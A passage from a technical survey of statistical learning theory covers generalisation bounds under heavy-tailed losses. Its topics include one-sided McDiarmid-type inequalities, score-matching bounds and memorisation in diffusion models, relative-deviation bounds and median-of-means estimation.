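Both sides equal 1 at u = 0, so it is enough to show that the right-hand side minus the left never decreases. Its derivative is uᵖ⁻¹ − 1 + e⁻ᵘ. For u ≤ 1 this is at least u − 1 + (1 − u) = 0, since uᵖ⁻¹ ≥ u and e⁻ᵘ ≥ 1 − u. For u ≥ 1 the derivative is positive, since uᵖ⁻¹ ≥ 1 and e⁻ᵘ > 0.

Now set u = βℓ(θ, z) for some β > 0 and take expectations. Since 1 + a ≤ eᵃ,

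E exp(−βℓ(θ, z)) ≤ 1 − βR(θ) + βᵖm/p ≤ exp(−βR(θ) + βᵖm/p).

So E exp(β(R(θ) − ℓ(θ, z))) is at most exp(βᵖm/p) for every β > 0, even if E exp(βℓ(θ, z)) is infinite. Chernoff's method with β = (t/m)^(1/(p−1)) completes the proof.

### From one predictor to the largest gap

Aminian extends the result to a finite class by a union bound. An infinite class needs an inequality for G itself, which is not an average. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, prove one. For a function f of the sample, let Uᵢ be the amount by which f could increase if only zᵢ changed. Let v be an upper limit, valid for every sample, on the sum Σᵢ Eᵢ Uᵢᵖ, where Eᵢ averages over zᵢ alone and keeps the other data points fixed. If v is finite for some p with 1 < p ≤ 2, then

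P(f − E f ≥ t) ≤ exp(−((p − 1)/p) · t^(p/(p−1)) / v^(1/(p−1))).

A finite v implies that f has an upper limit, but f may still take very large negative values and have infinite variance.

For an average, the exponential moments of the n terms multiply because the terms are independent. The difficulty for a general f is to find a substitute for this multiplication. Eshima and colleagues show that, for β > 0,

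ln E exp(β(f − E f)) ≤ max Σᵢ ln Eᵢ exp(β(f − Eᵢ f)),

where the maximum is over possible samples. Each term on the right involves only one random data point, and the scalar inequality with u = βUᵢ bounds it by βᵖEᵢUᵢᵖ/p. The sum is therefore at most βᵖv/p, and Chernoff's method gives the theorem.

They call this step reverse KL tensorisation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q, KL(P‖Q), is the expectation under P of ln(P/Q), and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Let P be the distribution of the sample, and let P_β be the distribution whose density relative to P is proportional to exp(βf). The left-hand side of the inequality equals KL(P‖P_β). The usual entropy method, which Maurer and Pontil use, works with the divergence in the other direction, KL(P_β‖P).

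In outline, the proof starts from the change in the mean of βf between P and P_β, which equals KL(P‖P_β) + KL(P_β‖P). Revealing the data points one by one, in random order, splits this change into n parts that each concern a single data point. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality bounds each part. It states that E_Q g ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P eᵍ for any function g with a finite exponential moment. The divergences from the n steps telescope to at most KL(P_β‖P), which cancels the same term in the sum and leaves only KL(P‖P_β) on the left.

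The reverse direction improves the constant when p < 2. Eshima and colleagues calculate that the usual entropy method multiplies the exponent by (p − 1)^(1/(p−1)), which is 1/4 at p = 1.5. The factor is 1 at p = 2, so both methods give the same bound there.

### A uniform bound from moments of single losses

For the largest gap, v turns out to be small. Suppose that the loss is never negative and that the p-th moment of the loss is bounded over the class:

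M_p = sup_θ E ℓ(θ, z)ᵖ < ∞ for some p with 1 < p ≤ 2.

Suppose also that the class is countable and that Radₙ(ℓ∘Θ) is finite. Corollary 3.14 of Eshima and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every θ satisfies

R(θ) ≤ R̂(θ) + 2 Radₙ(ℓ∘Θ) + M_p^(1/p) ((p/(p − 1)) · ln(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p).

To prove it, take f = G and ask how much G could increase if zᵢ changed. The best case is that the new point has zero loss for every predictor, so the largest possible value is at most

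Gᵢ = sup_θ [R(θ) − (1/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ ℓ(θ, zⱼ)].

Choose a θᵢ that attains this supremum, or comes arbitrarily close to it. With zᵢ back in the sample, the gap of θᵢ is Gᵢ − ℓ(θᵢ, zᵢ)/n. G is at least this large, so Uᵢ is at most ℓ(θᵢ, zᵢ)/n. Since θᵢ was chosen without using zᵢ, we can treat it as fixed in advance, and Eᵢ Uᵢᵖ is at most M_p/nᵖ. Summing the n terms gives v ≤ n^(1−p) M_p. The theorem then controls G − E G, and symmetrisation controls E G.

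The proof uses only the moments of one predictor's loss at a time, not the largest loss over the class on a single data point. In the running example, the second moment of one predictor's loss is at most M₂ = E g⁴ = 3, where g is a standard Gaussian. The largest loss over the class is ‖x‖², which has second moment 120, and the quantity corresponding to M₂ in Birrell's inequality is E h² = 174. The deviation is proportional to the square root of M₂ in the one-sided inequality and of E h² in Birrell's, so the one-sided inequality gives a deviation 7.6 times smaller than Birrell's.

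| Inequality for G − E G | Gaussian inputs | Heavy-tailed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Maurer and Pontil, with fourth moments | 0.045 | none |
| Birrell | 0.040 | none |
| Li and Liu | 0.041 | 0.17 |
| Eshima and colleagues, p = 2 | 0.0053 | 0.0064 |

The deviations are for δ = 0.01 and a million data points. The heavy-tailed inputs are those from the previous section, with length √6 P, where P has the Pareto tail t⁻⁵. For these inputs h has no exponential moment, so the light-tail inequalities do not apply. Li and Liu's method with second moments gives a deviation of 0.17. The one-sided bound hardly changes, because M₂ rises only from 3 to 4.5.

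For a loss in [0, B], M₂ is at most B², so the confidence term √(2M₂ ln(1/δ)/n) is at most twice the deviation term of the classical theorem. It is smaller than the classical term if M₂ < B²/4, for example when the loss is usually far below B. The bound also applies to a loss that can be negative but has a fixed lower limit, such as the log loss of a Gaussian density with known variance, after adding a constant to make the loss nonnegative.

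### The combined bound

The corollary leaves the complexity open, and a finite M_p alone does not make it small or even finite. The local Lipschitz condition supplies the missing bound. It also makes the loss continuous in θ, so the supremum over a ball equals the supremum over a countable dense subset, as the corollary requires. Neither Birrell nor Eshima and colleagues state the combination, which follows here by inserting Birrell's complexity bound into the corollary at p = 2. For k parameters in the unit ball and a nonnegative loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, every θ satisfies

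R(θ) ≤ R̂(θ) + 64 √(E L²) √(k/n) + √(2M₂ ln(1/δ)/n).

It is enough that L and the loss at one parameter value θ₀ have finite second moments. M₂ is then finite, because ℓ(θ, z) ≤ ℓ(θ₀, z) + L(z) d(θ, θ₀). No exponential moment, truncation or upper limit on the loss is necessary. However, both second moments depend on the unknown distribution and are hard to estimate reliably from a sample when the tails are heavy.

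In the running example, the complexity term is 4.43 and the confidence term is √(2 × 3 × 4.6/1,000,000) = 0.0053. Lowering δ from 0.01 to 10⁻¹² raises the confidence term only to 0.013. Going from a bound on the average over samples to one that holds for a single sample with high probability therefore adds almost nothing to the bound here, which is still vacuous because of its complexity term.

For this loss, the contraction lemma with a separate constant for each data point gives a much smaller complexity term, 0.044. With the one-sided inequality, the total is 0.049, the first informative high-probability bound for the running example. With Birrell's concentration inequality instead, the total is 0.084, so the choice of concentration inequality starts to matter once the complexity term is small.

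### Excess risk needs one bound in the other direction

The combined bound limits the risk of a trained predictor given its training error. To compare ERM with the best predictor θ⋆ in the class, one also needs to know that θ⋆ does not look much worse on the sample than it is. Since R̂(θ̂) ≤ R̂(θ⋆),

R(θ̂) − R(θ⋆) ≤ G + [R̂(θ⋆) − R(θ⋆)].

A single large observation can make the bracket large by raising the empirical risk of θ⋆. But θ⋆ is fixed before the sample is drawn, so the bracket involves no supremum, and an inequality for averages of independent variables is enough to bound it. If the loss of θ⋆ has finite variance s², Chebyshev's inequality bounds the bracket by s/√(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The excess risk is then at most the sum of this bound and the bound on G, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Birrell's high-probability theorem instead bounds the largest gap in both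 directions, so it needs exponential moments for the whole class.

In the running example, θ⋆ = 0 has zero loss and the bracket vanishes. Suppose instead that the labels are standard Gaussian noise, independent of the inputs. The best predictor is still θ⋆ = 0, but its loss is now y², which has variance 2. At δ = 0.01 and a million data points, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 0.014. A bound based on the exponential moments of y² would be about 0.0043, but Chebyshev's inequality also works for heavy-tailed noise, as long as y has a finite fourth moment.

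The term y² does not affect the choice of predictor, and we can remove it by working with the difference ℓ(θ, z) − ℓ(θ⋆, z), which equals ⟨θ, x⟩² − 2y⟨θ, x⟩ in this example. But the difference can be as low as −y², so it has no lower bound, and the one-sided inequality no longer applies.

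## Application to the training loss of diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images or other data by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Birrell applies the complexity bound for locally Lipschitz losses and the concentration inequality for unbounded differences to the training loss of these models.

### Denoising score matching

Let x be a data point in d dimensions and y a standard Gaussian vector, which here is noise rather than a label. A noising process turns x into

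w = e⁻ᶜᵗ x + νy,

where c ≥ 0 is a constant and ν is the noise level at time t. The score of the noisy data is the gradient of the logarithm of their density, and it points in the direction in which the density grows fastest in relative terms. A sampler that knows the score at every noise level can run the process backwards, from noise to data.

Nobody knows the density, but regression can estimate its score. The vector from w back to e⁻ᶜᵗx, divided by ν², is −y/ν. Denoising score matching trains a network s_θ(w, t) to predict this vector, with the loss

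ℓ(θ, (x, y)) = γ ‖s_θ(w, t) + y/ν‖²,

summed over several noise levels, each with its own weight γ. Many data points could have produced the same w, so no network can predict −y/ν exactly. Under squared loss the best prediction is the average of −y/ν given w, and this average equals the score. The population risk therefore exceeds its lowest possible value by exactly the weighted mean squared error of the network's score.

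A network that always outputs zero has loss ‖y‖²/ν² at a noise level with weight 1. This loss has mean d/ν² but is unbounded, even if the data are images whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1.

Drawing new noise takes almost no compute, so training uses m fresh draws for each of the n data points, typically one per pass through the data. The empirical risk is the average loss over all nm pairs of data point and draw. Pairs that share a data point are not independent, so Birrell treats each data point and its m draws as one observation, which leaves n independent observations.

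### Assumptions and conclusion

Birrell's Theorem 18 makes four assumptions, which must hold for every θ in Θ and at every noise level:

- The score network is Lipschitz in θ, with constant α + β‖w‖.
- Its output grows at most linearly: ‖s_θ(w, t)‖ ≤ a + b‖w‖.
- It is Lipschitz in w, with constant Λ.
- Every data point satisfies ‖x‖ ≤ r.

Let θ̂ be parameters whose empirical risk is within τ of the minimum. Write S(θ) for the weighted mean squared score error and S⋆ for its lowest value in the class. Then

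P(S(θ̂) ≥ S⋆ + C + τ + u) ≤ exp(−nu²/(16V))

for every u > 0 up to a threshold that grows with m. Beyond the threshold, the exponent is linear in u. The complexity term C is 4Cₙ(Θ) times the root mean square of L, with L averaged over the m draws. The number V measures how much one data point or one noise draw can change the largest gap.

Kazusato Oko and colleagues had already bounded the error of the generated distribution in 2023, but only for networks with uniformly bounded outputs. They therefore needed a separate argument that such networks can approximate the score well enough. Birrell's theorem applies directly to unbounded networks.

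### The Lipschitz constant at low noise

Take one noise level with weight 1 and let e_θ = s_θ(w, t) + y/ν be the prediction error. For two parameters θ₁ and θ₂ with errors e₁ and e₂,

|‖e₁‖² − ‖e₂‖²| ≤ ‖e₁ − e₂‖ (‖e₁‖ + ‖e₂‖).

The distance ‖e₁ − e₂‖ is at most (α + β‖w‖) d(θ₁, θ₂), and the bracket is at most 2(a + b‖w‖ + ‖y‖/ν). Since ‖w‖ ≤ r + ν‖y‖, the loss satisfies the local Lipschitz condition with

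L = 2(α + βr + βν‖y‖)(a + br + (bν + 1/ν)‖y‖).

Multiplying out gives L = A + B‖y‖ + C′‖y‖², where

A = 2(α + βr)(a + br),

B = 2βν(a + br) + 2(α + βr)(bν + 1/ν),

C′ = 2β(bν² + 1).

All moments of ‖y‖ are finite, so E L² is finite too.

If the network's constants stay fixed as ν goes to zero, only B diverges, in proportion to 1/ν. But a class with fixed constants may not contain the true score, which for bounded data can be as large as (r + ‖w‖)/ν². So a and b may have to grow like 1/ν², in which case A diverges like 1/ν², B still diverges like 1/ν, and C′ stays bounded.

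The weights can remove this divergence. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss equivalent to setting γ = ν², which multiplies L by ν². But the same factor multiplies the score error in the conclusion, so the theorem then constrains the score only weakly at low noise.

### Reusing data with fresh noise

The Lipschitz constant of one observation is the average of L over its m noise draws. To find its mean square, expand the square into m² products. In m of them a draw meets itself and contributes E L², while each of the others contributes (E L)². The mean square is therefore

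(1 − 1/m)(E L)² + (1/m) E L² = (E L)² + Var(L)/m.

As m grows, the square of the mean replaces the mean of the square. (If L also depends on x, the average over noise comes first, then the square, then the average over data.)

The benefit depends on how much L varies. If L = ‖y‖², which has mean d and variance 2d, the root mean square falls from √(d² + 2d) at m = 1 to d as m → ∞, so the complexity term shrinks by a factor of √(1 + 2/d).

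| Dimension d | Root mean square divided by d, m = 1 | The same, m = 10 | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.732 | 1.095 | 42% |
| 10 | 1.095 | 1.010 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 1.010 | 1.001 | 1.0% |
| 3,072 | 1.0003 | 1.00003 | 0.03% |

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. In so many dimensions ‖y‖² is almost constant, and averaging it changes nothing.

Reuse can reduce the true gap much more than it reduces the bound. Suppose the Gaussian inputs of the running example are the noise, so that the loss is ⟨θ, y⟩² and does not depend on the data. With infinitely many noise draws, the empirical risk equals the population risk for every θ and the gap is zero. The bound on the expected largest gap falls only from 4.43 to 4.05, because it averages L, which is a worst case over the parameters for each draw, instead of the loss itself.

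Reuse reduces the fluctuation term more. V is the sum of a data part, in which the noise is averaged out, and a noise part divided by m. In the noise-only example, which has no data part, Birrell's inequality gives a 99% deviation of 0.040 for one draw per data point and 0.0040 for 100 draws. The noise part matters most at low noise levels. If the network's constants stay fixed, it grows like 1/(mν⁴), while the data part grows like 1/ν². At ν = 0.01, making the two parts similar in size takes on the order of 10,000 draws per data point, ignoring constants.

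### Unbounded data

The fourth assumption, that the data are bounded, suits images because pixels have a limited range. In *A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality*, Birrell weakens it to require only that ‖x‖ be sub-Gaussian. The 2025 inequality cannot be used in this case because it does not allow the effect of replacing a variable to depend on earlier variables. When the data are unbounded, the effect of replacing a noise draw grows with ‖x‖, and the proof reveals each data point before its noise.

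The new inequality lets the effect of the noise depend on the data point that the noise belongs to. Hölder's inequality separates the data point's own contribution from the way it scales the effect of the noise. This introduces a constant factor, but Birrell chooses the exponents in Hölder's inequality so that its effect disappears as m grows. Birrell acknowledges that the Lipschitz and growth assumptions do not hold for all networks in use, though spectral normalisation, which limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, can enforce them.

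### What a bound on score error leaves out

A small score error does not guarantee good samples. Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, identify two further sources of error. The sampler starts from a Gaussian instead of the true distribution of fully noised data, and it stops at a small positive noise level instead of zero. Stopping closer to zero reduces the second error but requires the score at lower noise levels, where it is harder to estimate.

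The best compromise can still give a slow rate. For data in 10 dimensions with two square-integrable derivatives and a polynomial tail of exponent 3, the training part of their bound falls like n^(−0.048), up to logarithmic factors. Halving that part takes nearly two million times as much data.

Theorem 18 also requires a bounded parameter set, and its complexity term is vacuous for large networks. Two parameters in a unit ball are at most 2 apart, so the local Lipschitz condition limits the excess risk to 2 E L without any data. With the bound of 32√(k/n) on Cₙ(Θ), the complexity term is at least 128 (E L) √(k/n), which is below 2 E L only if n > 4,096k. A network with one million parameters would need about four billion data points. The smaller constants for ERM and for a single chain reduce this to about 19 data points per parameter, which is still far more than practical image models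 have.

### When diffusion models memorise

Reaching the minimum of the training loss is harmful if the network is sufficiently flexible. With infinitely many noise draws, the exact minimiser is the score of a mixture of n Gaussians centred at the scaled training points, and a sampler that uses it reproduces the training data. According to *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026), Bertrand and colleagues found in 2025 that randomness in the training target does not explain why these models generalise, and concluded that they generalise when the network fails to fit the optimal solution.

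Memorisation causes a generalisation gap at low noise. If ν is much smaller than the spacing between training points, the memorising score has almost zero loss on the training data but a loss of about Δ²/ν⁴ on a new data point at distance Δ from the nearest training point after scaling. With Δ = 1 and ν = 0.1 this is 10,000, while a network that outputs zero has an average loss of only 1,000 in 10 dimensions. A small enough uniform bound would therefore rule out memorisation, but the bounds for practical networks are much too large.

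Experiments suggest that training time explains why large networks often do not memorise. Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets, a type of convolutional network, with four million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale images of faces. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Copies appeared only after about 300 steps per training image, or 3 million steps for 10,000 images. With 32,768 images, the training and test losses were still close after 11 million steps, although the network had 122 parameters per image.

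When Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set in every step, so that every image had appeared equally often, larger sets still delayed memorisation in proportion to n. Seeing each image less often therefore does not fully explain the delay. They attribute it to the order in which gradient descent learns the training set's score. Networks learn the smooth part, which is close to the true score, early in training, and take much longer to learn the irregular part that encodes individual images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) supports this with a scaling argument for kernel methods, in which the time to learn the training set's score at a fixed low noise level is proportional to n.

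If training stops early, the network's training loss is above the minimum, and Theorem 18 adds the difference, τ, to its bound on the network's error. Early stopping therefore makes the bound larger, even when it keeps the learned score close to the true one.

*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai et al., 2025) studies networks too small to fit the training set exactly. It compares the training losses of a memorising model and a generalising one. The network size at which the memorising model's loss becomes lower predicts when trained networks start to memorise.

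However, the ratio of parameters to data does not explain everything. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained networks with 3 to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. More data delayed memorisation and improved the best images produced before it began. Larger networks memorised sooner but also produced better images beforehand. If only the ratio mattered, those images would have been worse.

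Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large-scale models do not memorise because training ends before memorisation would start. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, from the same year, calls it unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise. The experiments support Marion and Wu on the narrower question of copying, at least for small images, but a model that does not copy may still generate the wrong distribution.

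Common quality measures do not separate these failures. Marion and Wu found that the distance between generated and real images in feature space was nearly the same for training and test images, even after the model had begun to copy. The test loss detects memorisation but correlates poorly with visual quality. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) instead uses the information that a generated sample carries about which training set produced the model. This information is high for copies and low when models trained on different data generate nearly the same distribution. It would be zero for a model that generates pure noise, so it has to be combined with a measure of sample quality.

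## Infinite variance and robust alternatives to the sample mean

The Rademacher bound for locally Lipschitz losses contains √(E L²), so it is infinite if L has no second moment. This happens in the running example if the direction of x stays uniformly random but its length becomes √(10/3) P, where P has the Pareto tail t⁻³. Every predictor still has risk ‖θ‖², but L = 2‖x‖² now has a tail of order t^(−3/2), so E L² is infinite.

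### What the sample mean still achieves

A variable with the Pareto tail P(X > t) = t^(−3/2) for t ≥ 1 has mean 3 and infinite variance, and only its moments of order below 1.5 are finite. The largest of n draws is of order n^(2/3), so it contributes an amount of order n^(−1/3) to the sample mean. The sample mean's error is typically of the same order, whereas with finite variance it would be of order n^(−1/2). With a million draws, the largest is typically about 13,000 and contributes 0.013. In one sample out of 100, it exceeds 215,000 and raises the sample mean by more than 0.2.

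More generally, p finite moments with 1 < p ≤ 2 give the rate n^(−(p−1)/p), and this carries over to the Rademacher bound. On each sample the complexity is at most Lₙ Cₙ(Θ), where Lₙ is the root mean square of L over the sample. Only the averaging over samples used E L². For p ≤ 2,

√(Σᵢ L(zᵢ)²) ≤ (Σᵢ L(zᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p),

and Jensen's inequality then gives E Lₙ ≤ n^(1/p − 1/2) (E Lᵖ)^(1/p). For k parameters in the unit ball, the result is

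Radₙ(ℓ∘Θ) ≤ 32 (E Lᵖ)^(1/p) √k n^(−(p−1)/p).

At p = 2 this is Birrell's bound. Halving the right-hand side takes four times as much data at p = 2, eight times as much at p = 1.5, and 2,048 times as much at p = 1.1.

The constant 32 makes this bound vacuous for the running example with the heavier inputs. The contraction lemma with a separate constant for each data point gives a better bound on the expected largest gap, about 0.48 at a million points, compared with 0.044 for Gaussian inputs.

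### Entropy without second moments

The factor √k in this bound is larger than necessary. Ding, Li and Xue (2025), in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, prove two versions of Dudley's inequality for functions without a second moment. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that (E|f|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ σ for every function f in the class, for some p with 1 < p ≤ 2 (they write p = 1 + κ). It also assumes that the envelope F(z), the largest value of |f(z)| over the class, has finite mean. Let H(u) be the expected metric entropy at scale u, where the distance between f and g is the p-th root of the sample average of |f − g|ᵖ. Then, for every M > 0, the expected largest gap is at most, up to constants and smaller terms,

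inf_ε { ε + √(M^(2−p)/n) ∫_ε^σ √(H(u)/u^(2−p)) du } + (M/n) H(σ) + E[F; F > M],

where the last term is the mean of F restricted to the event F > M.

The proof uses the level M, but the data need no truncation. Where F ≤ M, every f satisfies f² ≤ M^(2−p)|f|ᵖ, so the p-th moment controls the size of a sum with random signs. Where F > M, the proof uses only the mean of F.

For k parameters and an envelope with p finite moments, the three terms of the bound are of order √(kM^(2−p)/n), kM/n and M^(1−p), up to logarithmic factors. All three are equal at M = (n/k)^(1/p), which gives the rate (k/n)^((p−1)/p). For k = 10 and p = 1.5, the k-dependent factor falls from √10 ≈ 3.2 to 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.2. The entropy H depends on the sample, but the local Lipschitz condition again reduces it to the entropy of Θ, with a correction for samples on which L is unusually large.

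Theorem 3.4 measures the distance between two functions by the largest value of w(z)|f(z) − g(z)|, for a weight w such that 1/w has p finite moments. This fits the local Lipschitz condition exactly. With w = 1/L, the distance between two losses is at most d(θ₁, θ₂), so any cover of the parameters is a cover of the losses. (One first subtracts the loss at a fixed θ₀, so that the weighted losses are bounded.) For 1 < p ≤ 2, the bound is then of order

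n^(−(p−1)/p) ∫ (ln N(u))^((p−1)/p) du, plus a term of order n^(−(p−1)/p).

The exponent (p − 1)/p is below 1/2 when p < 2, so this integral converges for some classes where Dudley's does not. If ln N(u) is of order u^(−a), Dudley's integral requires a < 2, whereas this one requires a < p/(p − 1), which is 3 at p = 1.5. Data with light tails also satisfy the theorem's assumptions for smaller p, so one can choose p small enough for the integral to converge. Choosing p/(p − 1) just above a gives almost the rate n^(−1/a) that stopping the chain early gives. Ding and colleagues conclude that a class too large for Dudley's integral behaves like a class without a second moment.

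### Noise tails and class size in least squares

For least squares, Ding and colleagues show how noise tails and class size together determine the rate. The labels are y = f⋆(x) + ξ, where the noise ξ has mean zero given x and p finite moments for some p > 1. The predictors are bounded, and their entropy in the sup norm is D ε^(−a) up to logarithms. The effective sample size is ñ = n/D.

Another parameter, s, between 0 and 1, describes smoothness. Roughly, if two predictors have a root-mean-square difference r, their largest difference is at most of order rˢ. Under mild conditions on the inputs, linear predictors have s = 1. For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues use s = 0, which allows two networks to differ greatly near one point and hardly at all elsewhere.

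Theorem 5.3 bounds the expected root-mean-square distance between the fitted function and f⋆. Up to logarithms, it is at most the approximation error of the class plus

ñ^(−min{1/(2+a), 1/(2a)}) + ñ^(−1/((2−s)p/(p−1) + sa)).

Of the two powers of ñ, the first is the rate for Gaussian noise and the second comes from the heavy tails. The larger one determines the overall rate, as in these examples.

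| Class | a | s | Rate with Gaussian noise | Moments needed for that rate | Rate at p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1 | ñ^(−1/2) | 2 | ñ^(−1/3) |
| Lipschitz, d = 1 | 1 | 2/3 | ñ^(−1/3) | 2.33 | ñ^(−0.21) |
| Lipschitz, d = 3 | 3 | 2/5 | ñ^(−1/6) | 1.5 | ñ^(−1/6) |
| Lipschitz, d = 10 | 10 | 1/6 | ñ^(−1/20) | 1.11 | ñ^(−1/20) |
| ReLU networks | 0 | 0 | ñ^(−1/2) | all | ñ^(−1/6) |

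Heavy tails matter less for the larger Lipschitz classes, because the size of the class already makes the rate slow. In 10 dimensions, noise with barely more than one finite moment gives the same exponent as Gaussian noise. For ReLU networks, however, every finite p lowers the exponent in the bound. A network that can change sharply near one data point can fit an outlier there with little increase in error elsewhere.

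Earlier results covered less of this range. According to Ding and colleagues, Qiyang Han and Jon Wellner (2019) assumed noise independent of the inputs, Arun Kuchibhotla and Rohit Patra (2022) assumed finite variance, and both excluded classes with a ≥ 2. Theorem 5.3 still assumes bounded predictors, so it does not cover the running example, in which the inputs are unbounded.

### Dividing the gap by a moment of the loss

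All of these bounds need an envelope with finite mean, which some problems lack. Importance weighting corrects for training inputs drawn from the wrong distribution by multiplying each loss by the ratio of the target density to the training density. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, point out that there is often no suitable envelope here, even for common distributions. For example, if the training inputs are standard Gaussian and the possible targets are Gaussians with mean μ and variance 1, the weight exp(μx − μ²/2) has mean 1 and second moment exp(μ²). But the largest weight over all μ is exp(x²/2), which has infinite mean.

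Their alternative is to compare each predictor's gap with a moment of its own loss. For a nonnegative loss,

R(θ) = ∫₀^∞ P(ℓ(θ, z) > t) dt,

so it is enough to control how far the sample frequency of the event ℓ(θ, z) > t falls below its probability, for all θ and t at once. A fixed allowance ε at every t would be useless, because its integral is infinite. A relative-deviation bound instead allows an error of ε P(ℓ > t)^(1/p), which shrinks in the tail. For p = 2 this is close to dividing the error by its standard deviation, since an event of small probability q has standard deviation about √q.

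By Markov's inequality, P(ℓ > t) is at most E ℓᵖ/tᵖ, so the allowance is at most ε(E ℓᵖ)^(1/p)/t. The integral of 1/t grows only logarithmically. For large t, the error cannot exceed P(ℓ > t), which has a finite integral. The total bound is therefore ε(E ℓᵖ)^(1/p) times a logarithmic factor.

Cortes, Mohri and Suresh (2020), in *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds*, state the result with covering numbers. Let N be the covering number of the losses at scale ρ/2, where the distance between two losses is their largest difference on 2n random points. For 1 < p ≤ 2 and a fixed ρ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, every θ satisfies

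R(θ) ≤ R̂(θ) + γ (E ℓ(θ, z)ᵖ)^(1/p) √(ln E N + ln(1/δ)) / n^((p−1)/p) + ρ,

where γ grows at most like ln n.

The bound therefore assumes a finite moment instead of an envelope, and it is smaller for a predictor with small losses. In the running example with Gaussian inputs, (E ℓ²)^(1/2) = √3‖θ‖². With p = 2, ρ = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and the constants from the proof, the gap is at most about 0.09 for ‖θ‖ = 1 and 0.002 for ‖θ‖ = 0.1. The combined bound from chaining is 4.43 for both.

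The expectation of the covering number is inside the logarithm, and heavy tails can make that expectation infinite. For example, a simple cover of 10 parameters has a size proportional to the tenth power of the largest L in the sample, which has infinite mean for Pareto inputs. The 2013 version avoids this problem by counting the ways the events ℓ(θ, z) > t can split the sample. For squared loss with linear predictors, this count grows only polynomially in n, whatever the tails.

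Vapnik stated one-sided bounds of this kind in 1998, but Cortes and colleagues found errors in the proofs. A lemma behind the relative-deviation bounds also lacked a proof until Greenberg and Mohri gave one in 2013. It states that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability above 1/n reaches or exceeds its mean with probability above 1/4.

### Median-of-means

One observation can move the sample mean arbitrarily far, and a better proof cannot remove this sensitivity to outliers. The median-of-means estimator limits the influence of any one observation by splitting the n observations into b blocks of equal size, averaging each block, and taking the median of the b averages.

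Suppose the observations have variance s². By Chebyshev's inequality, each of the b block averages misses the true mean by more than 2s√(b/n) with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by that much only if at least half the block averages do. The blocks are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this happens by exp(−2b(1/2 − 1/4)²) = exp(−b/8). With b = 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, the error is at most 5.7 s√(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. The table compares this bound with the one from Chebyshev's inequality for the plain average, in units of s/√n.

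| δ | Blocks | Median-of-means | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37 | 12.2 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 74 | 17.2 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 111 | 21.1 | 1,000 |

At δ = 0.01, median-of-means has no advantage over the plain average in these guarantees. For Gaussian observations it is clearly worse, since the plain average then has an error of only 2.6. Median-of-means helps at smaller δ, where Chebyshev's bound for the plain average grows like 1/√δ.

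The same argument works with infinite variance, but the error of a block average is of order (b/n)^((p−1)/p). Suppose a million draws of the Pareto variable with tail t^(−3/2) are split into 37 blocks of about 27,000. An observation of 215,000 raises the plain average by 0.2 and one block average by about 8, but it moves the median of the block averages by at most one place in their ordering. At a failure probability of one in a million, the plain average can exceed the true mean of 3 by 100. At the same failure probability, median-of-means with 111 blocks has an error of order (111/1,000,000)^(1/3), or about 0.05.

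This protection makes the estimate somewhat less accurate on ordinary samples. The average of one of the 37 blocks has a typical error 3.3 times that of the full average. For this Pareto variable, about two thirds of block averages fall below the true mean, so their median tends to be too low.

To choose a predictor, the estimate has to be accurate for every θ at once. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, prove such a result for 1 < p ≤ 2. Let v_p be an upper limit on the p-th central moment of the loss for any θ. Up to logarithmic factors, an error of at most ε for all θ takes

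n ≈ (v_p/εᵖ)^(1/(p−1)) · (ln N + ln(1/δ))

data points, where N is the size of a suitable finite approximation to the class. They note that the dependence on ε is optimal up to logarithms. Solving for ε gives the rate n^(−(p−1)/p) again, so median-of-means improves the dependence on δ but not the exponent of n.

Their proof swaps whole blocks between the sample and an independent ghost sample, instead of single data points as in ordinary symmetrisation. If the median is too far from the true mean for some predictor, so are at least half of its block averages, while nearly all of those in the ghost sample are close to it. For one predictor, random swaps produce such an imbalance with probability at most exp(−b/50), and a union bound over the approximation extends the argument to the whole class. Because the approximation may fail on up to 0.32% of the blocks, it can ignore blocks with extreme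 data, on which a cover of unbounded losses would need to be very fine.

The theorem has very large constants. It requires at least 7,002 blocks of (400·16ᵖ v_p/εᵖ)^(1/(p−1)) points each, and the version for linear regression requires even more blocks. In the running example with Gaussian inputs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it requires 48 million blocks of 20 million points, or about 10¹⁵ data points. With a million points, the contraction lemma with one-sided concentration already limits the gap of the plain average to 0.049. Høgsgaard and Paudice did not optimise the constants and note that proofs of this type often produce large ones.

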